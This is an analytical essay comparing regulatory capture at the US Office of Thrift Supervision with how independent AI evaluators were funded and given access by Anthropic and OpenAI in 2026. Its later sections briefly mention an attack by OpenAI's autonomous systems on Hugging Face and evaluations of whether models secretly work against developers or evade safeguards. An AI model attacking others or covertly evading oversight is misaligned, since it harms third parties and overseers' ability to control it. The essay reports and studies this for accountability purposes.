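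Objections often came from junior staff. When one examiner tried to restrict loans that required no proof of income or assets, the regional office overruled him. A policy official in Washington shared his concern, and the same office dismissed that official as a "lone ranger". After the collapse, the examiner in charge wrote that early opponents of such lending had let critics sway them. He recalled the argument that "our shops have to make these loans in order to be competitive".

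*Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the 2011 final report of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes a culture of deference at OTS. On the role of fees, it concludes only that conflicts of interest may have tempered enforcement.

### Countrywide changes supervisor

OTS competed for Countrywide as a new fee payer. Until March 2007, the OCC supervised Countrywide's bank and the Federal Reserve supervised the holding company that owned it. That month the bank exchanged its national charter for a thrift charter, which brought both companies under OTS.

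OTS offered three legal advantages, which it advertised in its annual report: federal rules on thrifts overrode state laws on lending and deposits, a thrift could open branches in any state, and a single agency supervised both the thrift and its parent. The Washington Post reported in 2008 that OTS had also promised more flexible oversight of mortgage lending, and that Countrywide executives who met with the agency said it had presented itself as less antagonistic than the OCC.

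Countrywide's bank, which had roughly $90 billion in assets, added an estimated $8 million to $10 million a year to OTS's fees, or 3 to 4 per cent of the agency's 2007 revenue. This estimate assumes that the bank paid about the same rate as Washington Mutual or a little more, as the fee schedule implies for a smaller thrift. It leaves out any charge to the parent company.

OTS doesn't deserve most of the blame for Countrywide's bad loans, because much of the damage dated from the years when the OCC and the Federal Reserve supervised the lender. The case is therefore better evidence of how OTS attracted a large firm than of how it examined one. Countrywide was already in serious difficulty by August 2007, five months after it switched to OTS, and in January 2008 Bank of America agreed to buy it for about $4.1 billion.

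### IndyMac's backdated capital

OTS faced a much simpler decision with IndyMac, a California thrift about a tenth of Washington Mutual's size. A thrift counted as "well capitalised" only if its capital was at least 10 per cent of its assets, with riskier assets counting for more. Below that level, it needed the FDIC's permission to accept brokered deposits, which financial firms collect from savers and place with banks that offer good rates. Brokered deposits can bring in money quickly, so losing them would have been a serious problem for IndyMac.

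The events went as follows:

1. IndyMac's first quarter ended on 31 March 2008.
2. In May its auditors found a problem with the first-quarter accounts that would have put the thrift below the 10 per cent line.
3. IndyMac's parent company put new capital into the thrift that month.
4. The director of OTS's West Region, Darrel Dochow, let IndyMac record $18 million of it as if the money had arrived by 31 March.
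5. IndyMac therefore reported that it was well capitalised for the quarter and did not need the FDIC's permission.
6. OTS closed IndyMac on 11 July. By the end of the year, the estimated loss to the insurance fund was $10.7 billion.

The backdating mattered because the 10 per cent line was meant to bring in a second agency when a thrift weakened, and OTS helped IndyMac avoid that. The $18 million was trivial beside the eventual loss, and refusing to backdate it would not have saved IndyMac. Thorson's office discovered the backdating and reported it to the Treasury Secretary. OTS placed the official on leave, and he later retired.

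The same regional director, Dochow, had approved Washington Mutual's weak board resolution two months earlier. He had also been a senior supervisor at the Bank Board in Washington in the 1980s, when it took supervision of Lincoln Savings away from the San Francisco examiners. Congress replaced the Bank Board in 1989 and changed how the agency was funded, but some of its staff stayed on.

### AIG and the reach of a thrift charter

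OTS came to supervise AIG, one of the world's largest insurers, because AIG owned a small thrift. OTS supervised every company that owned a thrift, known as a thrift holding company, whatever its other businesses. In 2007 it supervised 470 of them, with $8.5 trillion in American assets, including General Electric, Merrill Lynch, Morgan Stanley and Lehman Brothers.

European law then extended the agency's role, because the European Union wanted foreign financial groups operating there to have a supervisor in their home country that oversaw the whole group. European authorities accepted OTS as that supervisor for AIG, which spared the company a second layer of supervision in Europe. In its annual report, OTS called this acceptance a sign of "how well other nations regard the quality of OTS supervision".

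OTS, which had about 1,000 staff and whose main expertise was in home loans, now had to oversee AIG, a global insurance group. One AIG subsidiary, run largely from London, had sold credit default swaps, contracts in which AIG promised to cover losses on other firms' investments, including securities built from American mortgages. When the mortgages went bad, AIG's trading partners demanded cash that it did not have, and in September 2008 the Federal Reserve lent it $85 billion. Scott Polakoff, then acting director of OTS, told Congress in March 2009 that the agency had not foreseen how much damage the swaps could do.

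Fees do not explain this failure well. OTS was legally responsible for supervising a business it did not understand well enough, and a different source of income would not have given it the expertise it lacked.

### How OTS defended itself

OTS officials blamed Washington Mutual's collapse on a lack of liquidity, saying the thrift ran out of ready cash while it still had enough capital. Much of this is true. In the eight days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008, customers withdrew a net $16.7 billion from Washington Mutual. The thrift met the official standard for "well capitalised" until the day it closed. JPMorgan Chase bought it for $1.9 billion, and OTS told critics that the failure cost the insurance fund and taxpayers nothing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators did little to halt reckless practices at WaMu*.

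This defence is incomplete because depositors had good reason to worry about the loans. By early 2008 Washington Mutual's managers expected to lose $12 billion to $19 billion on home loans, and the inspectors general concluded that losses on risky lending would eventually have pushed its capital below the required level. The FDIC estimated that closing the thrift without a buyer would have cost about $41.5 billion, which would have emptied the insurance fund. OTS had also misjudged the thrift's liquidity, raising its liquidity grade from 2 to 1, the best possible, in September 2007, a year before the run.

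Reich also offered a broader defence. *The Second S&L Scandal*, a critical study published by the Center for Responsible Lending in January 2009, quotes him as saying it was not surprising that thrifts suffered in a housing slump, since they concentrated on mortgages. The law did require this concentration, and OTS could not have told its thrifts to become ordinary commercial banks. But it could have objected more forcefully to loans made without proof of income, which no law required thrifts to make.

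### Abolition

The inspectors general released their evaluation on 16 April 2010, the day of the Senate hearing on OTS. Three months later, President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act, which abolished OTS.

The Act kept the thrift charter but removed most of the advantages that OTS had advertised. Federal thrifts lost their special protection from state law and now have the same protection as national banks. Other banks gained the right to open branches across state lines. The Federal Reserve took over supervision of parent companies, so a federal thrift and its owner no longer share a supervisor. The Act also made it harder for troubled banks to change charters.

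Congress did not abolish fee funding. Federal thrifts now pay their assessments to the OCC.

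## Was it the fee or the freedom to switch?

Congress kept the fees but restricted charter changes, which makes sense if the freedom to switch supervisors did more harm than the fees. But OTS may have been lenient for other reasons too, and a different source of income would not have removed all of them.

### Five explanations

The simplest explanation is fee dependence. An agency that gets about an eighth of its income from one thrift has a reason not to upset it. Federal Financial Analytics, a consultancy, warned while OTS still existed that mergers could make both OTS and the OCC too dependent on a few very large payers. It saw no evidence that this had yet led to forbearance, meaning leniency towards a troubled bank, but thought further mergers might lead to it.

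Competition between supervisors could have the same effect. Arthur Burns, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, warned of a "competition in laxity" between bank supervisors in a 1974 speech to the American Bankers Association, *Maintaining the Soundness of Our Banking System*. An agency that wants to attract or keep banks can relax a rule or put off an unwelcome order, and its rivals may then feel they have to do the same. This can happen even without fees, because an agency that charges nothing may still want more banks to justify its budget and staff. Henderson and Tung (2012), in *Reverse Regulatory Arbitrage*, call the pre-crisis system, in which banks picked their regulators, a race to the bottom.

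Competition between regulators also has defenders, who argue that being able to choose a supervisor protects banks from an overbearing one and makes it easier to try new ideas. Blair and Kushmeider credit state-chartered banks with introducing cash machines, interest-bearing current accounts and adjustable-rate mortgages. Adjustable-rate mortgages might have spared many thrifts their losses in the early 1980s.

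OTS's leaders may also have sincerely believed in light supervision, which would have made them lenient no matter who paid the agency. Khademian (2009) writes that George W. Bush, like many presidents before him, took office with strong negative views of the permanent bureaucracy. The president appointed OTS's director, and the agency publicly promised to keep its burden on thrifts to a minimum. It also cut a quarter of its staff while running surpluses.

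Weak capacity is a different kind of explanation. An agency can fail to act on a danger because it does not understand it, and the OTS's supervision of AIG is the clearest example.

Finally, any supervisor of thrifts would have done badly in 2008, because the law tied thrifts to housing. The Center for Responsible Lending counted five thrifts with $354 billion in assets that collapsed that year, and another seven with $350 billion that found buyers or became entangled in their parent companies' bankruptcies. OTS's narrow mandate may also have influenced its judgment. An agency that supervises only thrifts and their owners depends on the thrift charter for its existence, so it has a reason to promote that charter even if no single thrift is threatening to leave.

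### What strictness costs a supervisor

Fee dependence and competition are easier to tell apart with a simple formula:

*expected cost of strictness = revenue × client's share × added chance that the client leaves*

The "added chance" is how much a supervisor's strictness raises the probability that the client leaves within a year. A client that would have left anyway adds nothing to the cost.

Washington Mutual provided $29.1 million of OTS's revenue in fiscal 2007, or about 12 per cent of a total of about $243 million. If a formal order about the thrift's lending had raised the chance of its leaving OTS by 20 percentage points, the order would have had an expected cost to the agency of $5.8 million a year. That equals the average cost of 27 OTS employees, or nearly a quarter of the agency's fiscal 2007 surplus.

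The 20 per cent is only an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Client | Annual fee ($m) | Added chance of leaving | Expected annual cost of strictness ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Mutual | 29.1 | 50% | 14.6 |
| Washington Mutual | 29.1 | 20% | 5.8 |
| Washington Mutual | 29.1 | 2% | 0.6 |
| Washington Mutual, if it could not leave | 29.1 | 0 | 0 |
| A client that provides all of OTS's revenue and cannot leave | 242.8 | 0 | 0 |

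Under this formula, strictness costs the supervisor nothing if the client cannot leave, however large the fee, or if the supervisor collects no fee.

Blair and Kushmeider report that 350 thrifts became state savings banks under the FDIC between 1989 and 2004. That is about 23 a year, from a group that shrank from roughly 2,600 to 885, so between 1 and 3 per cent of thrifts made this switch in an ordinary year. We can infer little from this rate about how a very large thrift would have reacted to a formal order.

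Washington Mutual could have saved money by leaving OTS. It was paying about $29 million a year, while a national bank with $300 billion in assets owed about $21.7 million under the OCC's schedule of January 2004. But a lender that wanted to keep making option mortgages had few attractive alternatives. According to the official inquiry into the financial crisis, cited in *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013), Countrywide moved to OTS because the OCC had begun to look harder at its property appraisals and the Federal Reserve had expressed adverse views on option mortgages. Washington Mutual would have faced the same two agencies if it had become a national bank. A threat to leave is weak if the alternatives are stricter, so the true figure for Washington Mutual may have been well below 20 per cent.

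The formula leaves out the effect of a thrift's size. OTS's fees rose with a thrift's assets, so strict supervision could reduce OTS's income even if the thrift kept OTS as its regulator. If an order had made Washington Mutual shrink by 10 per cent, OTS would have lost less than $3 million a year. A fee that didn't depend on size would avoid this problem.

The example also leaves out the fees an agency loses when a thrift fails, which give a fee-funded supervisor a financial reason to be strict and keep its clients sound. If leniency raised the chance of failure by 20 percentage points, the agency would lose as much in expected fees as it would by issuing the order in the example. But a client that is angry about an order may leave within months, while a client with bad loans may take years to fail, and the agency may have a different director by then.

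### What banks and supervisors did about fees

Thrifts appear to have chosen their supervisors partly on cost. From 1990, a state-chartered savings and loan had to pay both its state and OTS. A federal thrift paid only OTS, and a state savings bank paid only its state, because the FDIC examined it for free. Blair and Kushmeider found that the number of state-chartered savings and loans under OTS or its predecessor fell from 1,441 in 1984 to 104 in 2004. States chartered 34 new thrifts from 1989 to 2004, and 33 of them chose the FDIC as their federal supervisor.

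The 1989 reform changed more than fees. It also took away most of the special powers that had made a state charter worth having, and some thrifts may have wanted to escape the bad reputation of savings and loans. Blair and Kushmeider doubt that reputation was the main reason for switching, since a thrift could change its name without changing its charter. They also compare California, which offered no savings bank charter, with Illinois, which created one after the reform. The share of thrifts with state charters fell from 73 per cent in 1984 to zero in 2004 in California, but rose from 44 to 52 per cent in Illinois. Illinois thrifts were apparently willing to keep a state charter as long as they did not have to pay twice for it.

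Supervisors noticed when banks left. Twenty-eight national banks switched to state charters in 1994 and another 15 in 1995. Chase Manhattan also left the OCC in 1995, when it merged with Chemical Bank and kept Chemical's New York charter. Starting that year, the OCC cut its fees several times and stopped raising them with inflation. It resumed the inflation adjustment in 2001, but only for the first $20 billion of a bank's assets. In 2002 it raised fees for the smallest banks by at least 64 per cent, while many larger banks got smaller increases or cuts.

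These changes show that a supervisor can compete on price without supervising any bank less strictly. The big banks benefited most, presumably because the OCC would have lost far more in fees if one of them had left than if a smaller bank had. Price competition can still weaken supervision. Blair and Kushmeider worried that it would leave agencies short of money just as the largest banks were becoming harder to examine.

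In 2004 New York's banking department lost two banks that had together paid for about 30 per cent of its budget. JPMorgan Chase Bank, with $967 billion in assets, and HSBC Bank USA, with $99 billion, both exchanged their New York charters for national ones. The department had already been looking for broader sources of income, because banks covered all its costs but made up only a tenth of the institutions it licensed. From fiscal 2005 it also charged annual fees to the others, such as mortgage brokers and cheque cashers. To make its charter more attractive, it proposed giving state banks the same powers as national banks.

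The two banks may have left for reasons other than New York's strictness. JPMorgan had just merged with Bank One, and the combined company had operations in all 50 states, with four national charters and one from New York. A national charter let a bank operate across the country under one set of rules. The formula includes only departures caused by strictness.

### Two examiners at the same bank

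It is much harder to establish whether supervisors also compete by giving better grades. If banks under one agency get better grades than banks under another, the first agency may be more lenient, or it may have better banks. Comparing a bank's grades before and after it switches doesn't solve the problem, because the bank decides when to switch. According to Agarwal and colleagues, earlier studies by Rosen and by Rezende suggest that banks shop for softer regulators by changing charters, merging or moving. This makes it difficult to measure the regulator's own effect on grades.

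Agarwal and colleagues got round the problem by using a rule that took the choice away from the bank. Under a 1994 law intended to reduce paperwork, a state agency and a federal one (the Federal Reserve or the FDIC) take turns examining most healthy state-chartered banks, with 12 or 18 months between examinations. The schedule does not depend on how well the bank is doing, so the researchers could use records from 1996 to 2010 to compare how the two kinds of examiner graded the same bank.

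Federal examiners were tougher. They made 62 per cent of all downgrades and 69 per cent of downgrades to a grade of 3 or worse, while state examiners made 55 per cent of upgrades. On average, a bank's composite grade worsened by about 0.07 points after the first federal examination and improved by about 0.05 after the state examination that followed. These changes are small because grades seldom change. The gap was widest for the management grade, which leaves the most room for judgment.

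Banks also held more capital, admitted to more bad loans and reported lower profits while a federal examiner was in charge. Some of these changes began up to two quarters before the federal examiners arrived, which suggests that banks were preparing for them. The researchers found no sign that the tougher examiners made banks lend less.

The more lenient a state's grades were relative to federal grades, the more bank failures it later had. A bank whose gap between state and federal grades was one standard deviation wider than usual was about 40 per cent more likely to end up with a grade of 4 or 5. This held after the researchers allowed for the bank's past grades and for how often the two examiners disagreed in either direction. They concede that it does not prove leniency caused these outcomes.

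The state agencies depend on fees and the Federal Reserve and the FDIC do not, so fees could explain these results, but so could other differences between state and federal agencies. The study examined which differences mattered. The table gives the estimated increase in state leniency, relative to federal examiners, for a one-standard-deviation change in each factor.

| Change | Increase in state leniency | Possible reason |
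|---|---|---|
| Higher local unemployment | About 50% | State officials want to protect local jobs and lending |
| Larger bank | About 30% | Higher fees, easier exit, more local jobs, or a bank that is harder to understand |
| Fewer examiners who later get jobs in finance | About 25% | Less able examiners |
| Slower growth in house prices | About 20% | State officials want to protect the local economy |
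| Less spending on training | About 10% | Less able examiners |

The result for larger banks is the only one that bears on fees, and it is ambiguous. The researchers did not know what each bank paid, so they used size as a substitute. A large bank pays more, but it can also leave more easily, because changing charter costs about the same for a bank of any size. It also employs more local people and is more complicated to examine. The study therefore doesn't show whether state examiners were lenient because a big bank paid a lot or because it could switch to another regulator.

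Examiners in the lenient states moved to jobs in finance less often, the opposite of what we would expect if examiners went easy on banks in the hope of being hired. The researchers conclude that banks hire good examiners and that good examiners are strict. This is plausible, but the rate of these moves, taken from career histories on a networking website, reflects both the examiners' ability and their temptation to go easy on banks, and the two effects could partly cancel out.

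The study's explanation of the gap also changed between versions. The abstract of the 2012 version of *Inconsistent Regulators* listed capture by the industry among the factors that could explain some of the differences between states. The 2013 version reports no support for corruption, in which it includes capture, and gives the most weight to concern for the local economy. Both versions found that state examiners were more lenient, and other researchers still build on that finding. For example, *Supervising Failing Banks* (2026) uses the same rotation to study how early strictness affected banks in the financial crisis.

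Capture through personal ties may still happen elsewhere. Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage (2023), in *Regulatory Connections and Public Subsidies*, looked at bank boards instead of examiners and found that almost a third of American banks had at least one director who had worked for or advised a bank regulator. These banks shifted more of their risk onto the public safety net than other banks did. Lim and colleagues think the connections biased regulators in the banks' favour, which they consider more likely than an exchange of favours. A ban on fees would not affect this kind of influence.

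### OTS beside the OCC

The OCC is the obvious comparison for OTS, since it was also funded by fees and could lose banks to state regulators. If those two conditions were enough to make a supervisor fail, the OCC should have done about as badly as OTS.

Congress kept the OCC even though it had failures besides Countrywide. Citibank was a national bank, and its parent, Citigroup, needed $45 billion of government capital in 2008.

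Some scholars think OTS got worse treatment than it deserved. Donelson and Zaring examined its performance during the crisis in *Requiem for a Regulator* (2011). Zaring's summary of that work, *The Final Days of the Office of Thrift Supervision* (The Regulatory Review, 2012), argues that OTS may not deserve some of the criticism, and notes that it was the smallest federal bank regulator and the only one the Dodd-Frank Act punished. *Scoundrel or Scapegoat?*, published in Administration & Society, compared OTS with the OCC, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve on various measures and found that it was not consistently the worst. The article suggests that Congress made OTS a scapegoat.

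If OTS was no worse overall than the Federal Reserve and the FDIC, which lost little when a bank left, then fees don't explain weak supervision in general well. Too much faith in the housing market would explain it better. The FDIC also accepted Washington Mutual's good grades until 2008, although it collected no supervisory fees from the thrift.

However, an average can hide special treatment of one client. Washington Mutual held more than four-fifths of the assets of the five thrifts that collapsed in 2008. A supervisor could be reasonably strict with hundreds of small thrifts but too lenient with the one that provided an eighth of its funding, and still look ordinary in a comparison that counted each thrift once. Fee dependence predicts this pattern. The comparative studies therefore defend OTS's overall record better than its handling of Washington Mutual.

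Agarwal and colleagues also compared grades across all banks and thrifts, and again found that the Federal Reserve and the FDIC graded more strictly than the states. OCC and OTS grades also looked stricter at first, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers compared grades for the same bank and allowed for changes over time. So the two agencies that charged no examination fees were measurably stricter than the states, while the fee-funded OCC and OTS were not. But the OCC and OTS estimates depend largely on banks that chose to change supervisor, and the researchers decline to draw conclusions from them.

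### Separating the causes

Weak capacity explains OTS's failure at AIG much better than its failure at Washington Mutual, where the agency mostly lacked the will to act on what its examiners found. The housing mandate explains why so many thrifts got into trouble at once, but not why OTS gave good grades to a thrift whose lending it kept criticising.

Fee dependence, competition and a belief in light supervision are hard to separate at OTS, because each would have led to the same decisions. A director who believed in deregulation would have gone easy on Washington Mutual, and so would one who was afraid of losing its fees. The best evidence of competition is that OTS tried to win Countrywide as a client when the company was becoming annoyed with the OCC. Even then, OTS may have sincerely thought that the OCC was too strict.

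OTS, the OCC and the state agencies all supervised firms that could switch to another regulator, so their records cannot show what fees do on their own. Showing that would require a supervisor funded by fees from firms that cannot leave. The nearest example is the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac paid for it and could not choose another supervisor. According to the formula, strictness should have cost the office no revenue. It was still weak, because the two companies could put pressure on it through Congress.

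## How AI evaluators are paid at the end of 2026

AI evaluators work under private agreements with the developers they examine. Some of the most important agreements in force at the end of 2026 involve no fee, but the developer still controls most of what the evaluator needs.

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because some of the worst dangers may arise while a company is using a model internally. It adds that tests of the finished version could not have caught the recent attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September 2026, after details of that attack came out, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent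 evaluators work inside their companies. OpenAI's Sam Altman spoke of "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also pledged to work with independent evaluators or auditors.

### Accenture at Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Its staff will attack new models to find weaknesses, assess whether the models behave as intended, and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

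Anthropic pays its evaluator directly, but does not defend this as a permanent system. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic said that the money should come from pooled or government sources, but that neither existed yet.

The fee probably matters little to Accenture as a whole. A billion dollars over five years is $200 million a year, about 0.3 per cent of Accenture's revenue of roughly $70 billion in fiscal 2025. Washington Mutual, by comparison, supplied about 12 per cent of OTS's revenue. Accenture's fees may also come to much less than $200 million a year, because the announcement describes the billion dollars as investment in capacity. But Faculty is far smaller than Accenture, its parent, so the same money could matter a great deal to the people who do the evaluating.

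Accenture has a larger interest in Anthropic's commercial success. In December 2025, nine months before the evaluation deal, Anthropic (2025) announced that the two companies were forming a joint business group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude, Anthropic's model. Tens of thousands of Accenture's developers were to use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the company's largest deployment ever. The companies also planned a joint product to help businesses adopt Claude Code. Accenture therefore earns money by helping clients use the model that Faculty now evaluates, and a damaging report on Claude's safety could hurt Accenture's sales.

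Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. A company of Accenture's size could meet that standard and still contain a division whose growth depends on Claude. Anthropic, however, presents Accenture's commercial work as an advantage, because the firm knows how businesses use AI in practice.

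### METR at Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models. METR funds this work itself, so Anthropic has no fee to withdraw. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto the conclusions they publish. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and has held early discussions with Hugging Face.

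METR had already criticised Anthropic in public. In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a risk report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR then updated its review to account for changes Anthropic planned to make. METR (2026) also promised to publish another review if anything in the revised report materially affected its opinion.

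A second example came on 5 November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using internal company data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. In a separate review, it said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. METR was willing to report both findings even though they could annoy its host.

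Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. METR could publish its conclusion, but readers could not check much of the reasoning behind it. Anthropic's reason may well be sincere, since a safety-minded company would want to keep a method for improving models faster from its competitors, but a company would also keep such a method secret for profit.

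### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit research laboratory, and Goodfire is a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. The table uses Transluce's own account for Transluce and the descriptions in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) for the other three.

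| Assessor | What it examines | What it works with |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice | Selected models, including unreleased ones and copies saved during training; training data; test results; monitoring systems; some researchers |
| Goodfire | Problems in training runs | The internal workings of models, studied on Goodfire's own platform |
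| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed | Copies of the model saved during the run; training and test records; monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | A handful of models and their written reasoning; selected tests; records of earlier test runs |

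Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for its six-week pilot. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI pays for computing power and provides devices and a place to work. OpenAI is also supplying the computing power and tools for Apollo's tests. We can't infer from Transluce's terms whether OpenAI pays Apollo, Goodfire or METR.

Goodfire's role is the least like an auditor's, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make models safer. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The work may be very useful, but it is closer to consultancy than to outside scrutiny. Mowshowitz also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which is some evidence that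 Goodfire values its independence.

Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this right to explain the conditions of its work as an essential part of the agreement.

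Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it before publication and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce is also not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one of them. This is a serious restriction, because danger from internal models was one of the main reasons for letting evaluators inside. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone other than the company's managers will see them, but the public won't.

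Several researchers told NPR that the programme fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. According to Mowshowitz, former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. He agrees that OpenAI has not kept the promise, but he welcomes the programme because the assessors are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet existed for embedded evaluation and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

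### How much testing outsiders do

Developers still do most of the testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 ICML conference on machine learning, gives a rough idea of the proportions, based on 75 system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model and how it was tested. The paper identifies 519 evaluations and traces each to the organisation that ran it and that organisation's funders.

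*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* reports that 68 per cent of the evaluations were internal, leaving about 166 that were not. The same few outside organisations appeared repeatedly in different developers' cards, and developers funded some of the organisations that helped to evaluate them. The outside evaluators' funding came from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and was significantly more concentrated than it would have been by chance.

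The comparison with chance is a fairly weak test. Few donors know or care about AI evaluation, so we would expect the ones who do to appear often. The 68 per cent also counts all evaluations equally, so a quick automated test may count as much as months of work by an outside team. A system card contains only what its developer chose to include, and the researchers could trace only the funding that evaluators and funders disclosed. Their count of outside evaluations could therefore be too high or too low, but any undisclosed ties would make the true number of links between developers and evaluators higher than they found.

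### Donors with a stake in the developers

An evaluator that refuses fees needs other funding, and many of the willing donors made their fortunes in AI. At Transluce, for example, 32 per cent of revenue in 2025 came from Anthropic employees and 6 per cent from OpenAI employees, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. These were unrestricted personal donations. Transluce received nothing from the companies themselves and, as of November 2026, had never carried out a paid evaluation.

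Anthropic's employees therefore provided a larger share of Transluce's revenue than Washington Mutual did of OTS's. The comparison is unfair to Transluce in one respect, because Washington Mutual was a single payer that could have taken all its fees elsewhere, while the donors are individuals who may disagree with their employer and with one another. Some may give because they want someone to watch the company they work for. The money could also bias Transluce against OpenAI, its current subject, since a third of its 2025 revenue came from employees of OpenAI's main rival.

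The 38 per cent may also be too low as a measure of money from people with a financial stake in AI companies. Transluce counts a donor as a developer's employee only if they worked there at the time of the gift. That definition would leave out outside investors and former employees who still hold shares.

METR has historical ties to such investors. It grew out of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million for the center in 2022. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, was an early investor in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic.

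Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that connections like these run through the whole field. The essay concerns the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group that has published an open letter on how embedded evaluation should work. Bak-Coleman describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move freely among all three. One of the examples is Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and worked for a philanthropic organisation before co-founding the evaluator Guidelight. Another is Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, who was also a founding adviser to Transluce. SE Gyges raises a narrower version of the same doubt in an essay titled *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*

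Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if a charity funded by investors in BP and Shell paid for the organisations that inspected those companies. AI evaluators might reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that some former employees have sold theirs. Bak-Coleman anticipates this and answers that the public has to be able to trust the evaluators, whatever individuals intend, and may reasonably refuse to trust people with so many connections to the industry.

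Evaluators have rules meant to deal with this problem. Transluce accepts no money that would give a donor editorial control and, as an organisation, holds no equity in developers. It also bars anyone who works for a developer, or who has a significant financial interest in one (including through a spouse or dependent), from evaluating that developer's systems. METR's conflict policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, requires a full written account of the potential conflicts of everyone working on a risk assessment. METR then considers whether publishing that account would make a reasonable outsider trust the assessment materially less.

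These rules deal better with the interests of individual staff than with those of donors, because a researcher with Anthropic shares can step aside but everyone at the organisation depends on its budget. However, Bak-Coleman offers no case in which a donor changed a finding, and METR's public criticism of Anthropic counts against the suspicion that METR protects the company. That evidence is limited, since readers can't see any criticisms that an evaluator decided to leave out.

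### What developers control besides money

An evaluator that takes no fee still depends on the developer for access. OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets any access beyond what the two have already agreed. Each member of Transluce's embedded staff needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. But Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and it can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's safety committee.

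Publicly funded evaluators still depend on developers for access to unreleased models. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government bodies, so no developer or private donor can cut their budgets. In late 2024 the two countries' institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, but only because the companies had agreed to it.

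Computing power is a smaller concern, though testing large models can be expensive. METR has accepted free model access and computing credits from developers while taking no payment for its evaluations. Transluce's policy also permits such support but requires Transluce to disclose it. A developer that supplies the computing power for a test can affect how thorough the test is, even if it never comments on the results.

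Developers also have a say in what evaluators publish. In early October 2026 they were still seeking more control, according to a Reuters investigation described by Stan (2026) in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. Two people familiar with the negotiations said that until at least 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over publication. Weeks earlier, both companies had promised to let evaluators work freely. The companies feared that findings would reveal trade secrets and that embedded staff would take what they learned to rivals.

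Anthropic replied that the evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish. It kept a right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models worked. This exception seems to fit Accenture, which Anthropic pays, better than METR, which it does not pay. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports and that evaluators could tell readers when it had made large cuts. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. A short delay is normal in computer security, where publishing a weakness too early helps attackers, but a long delay would let a developer release a model before the public learned what was wrong with it.

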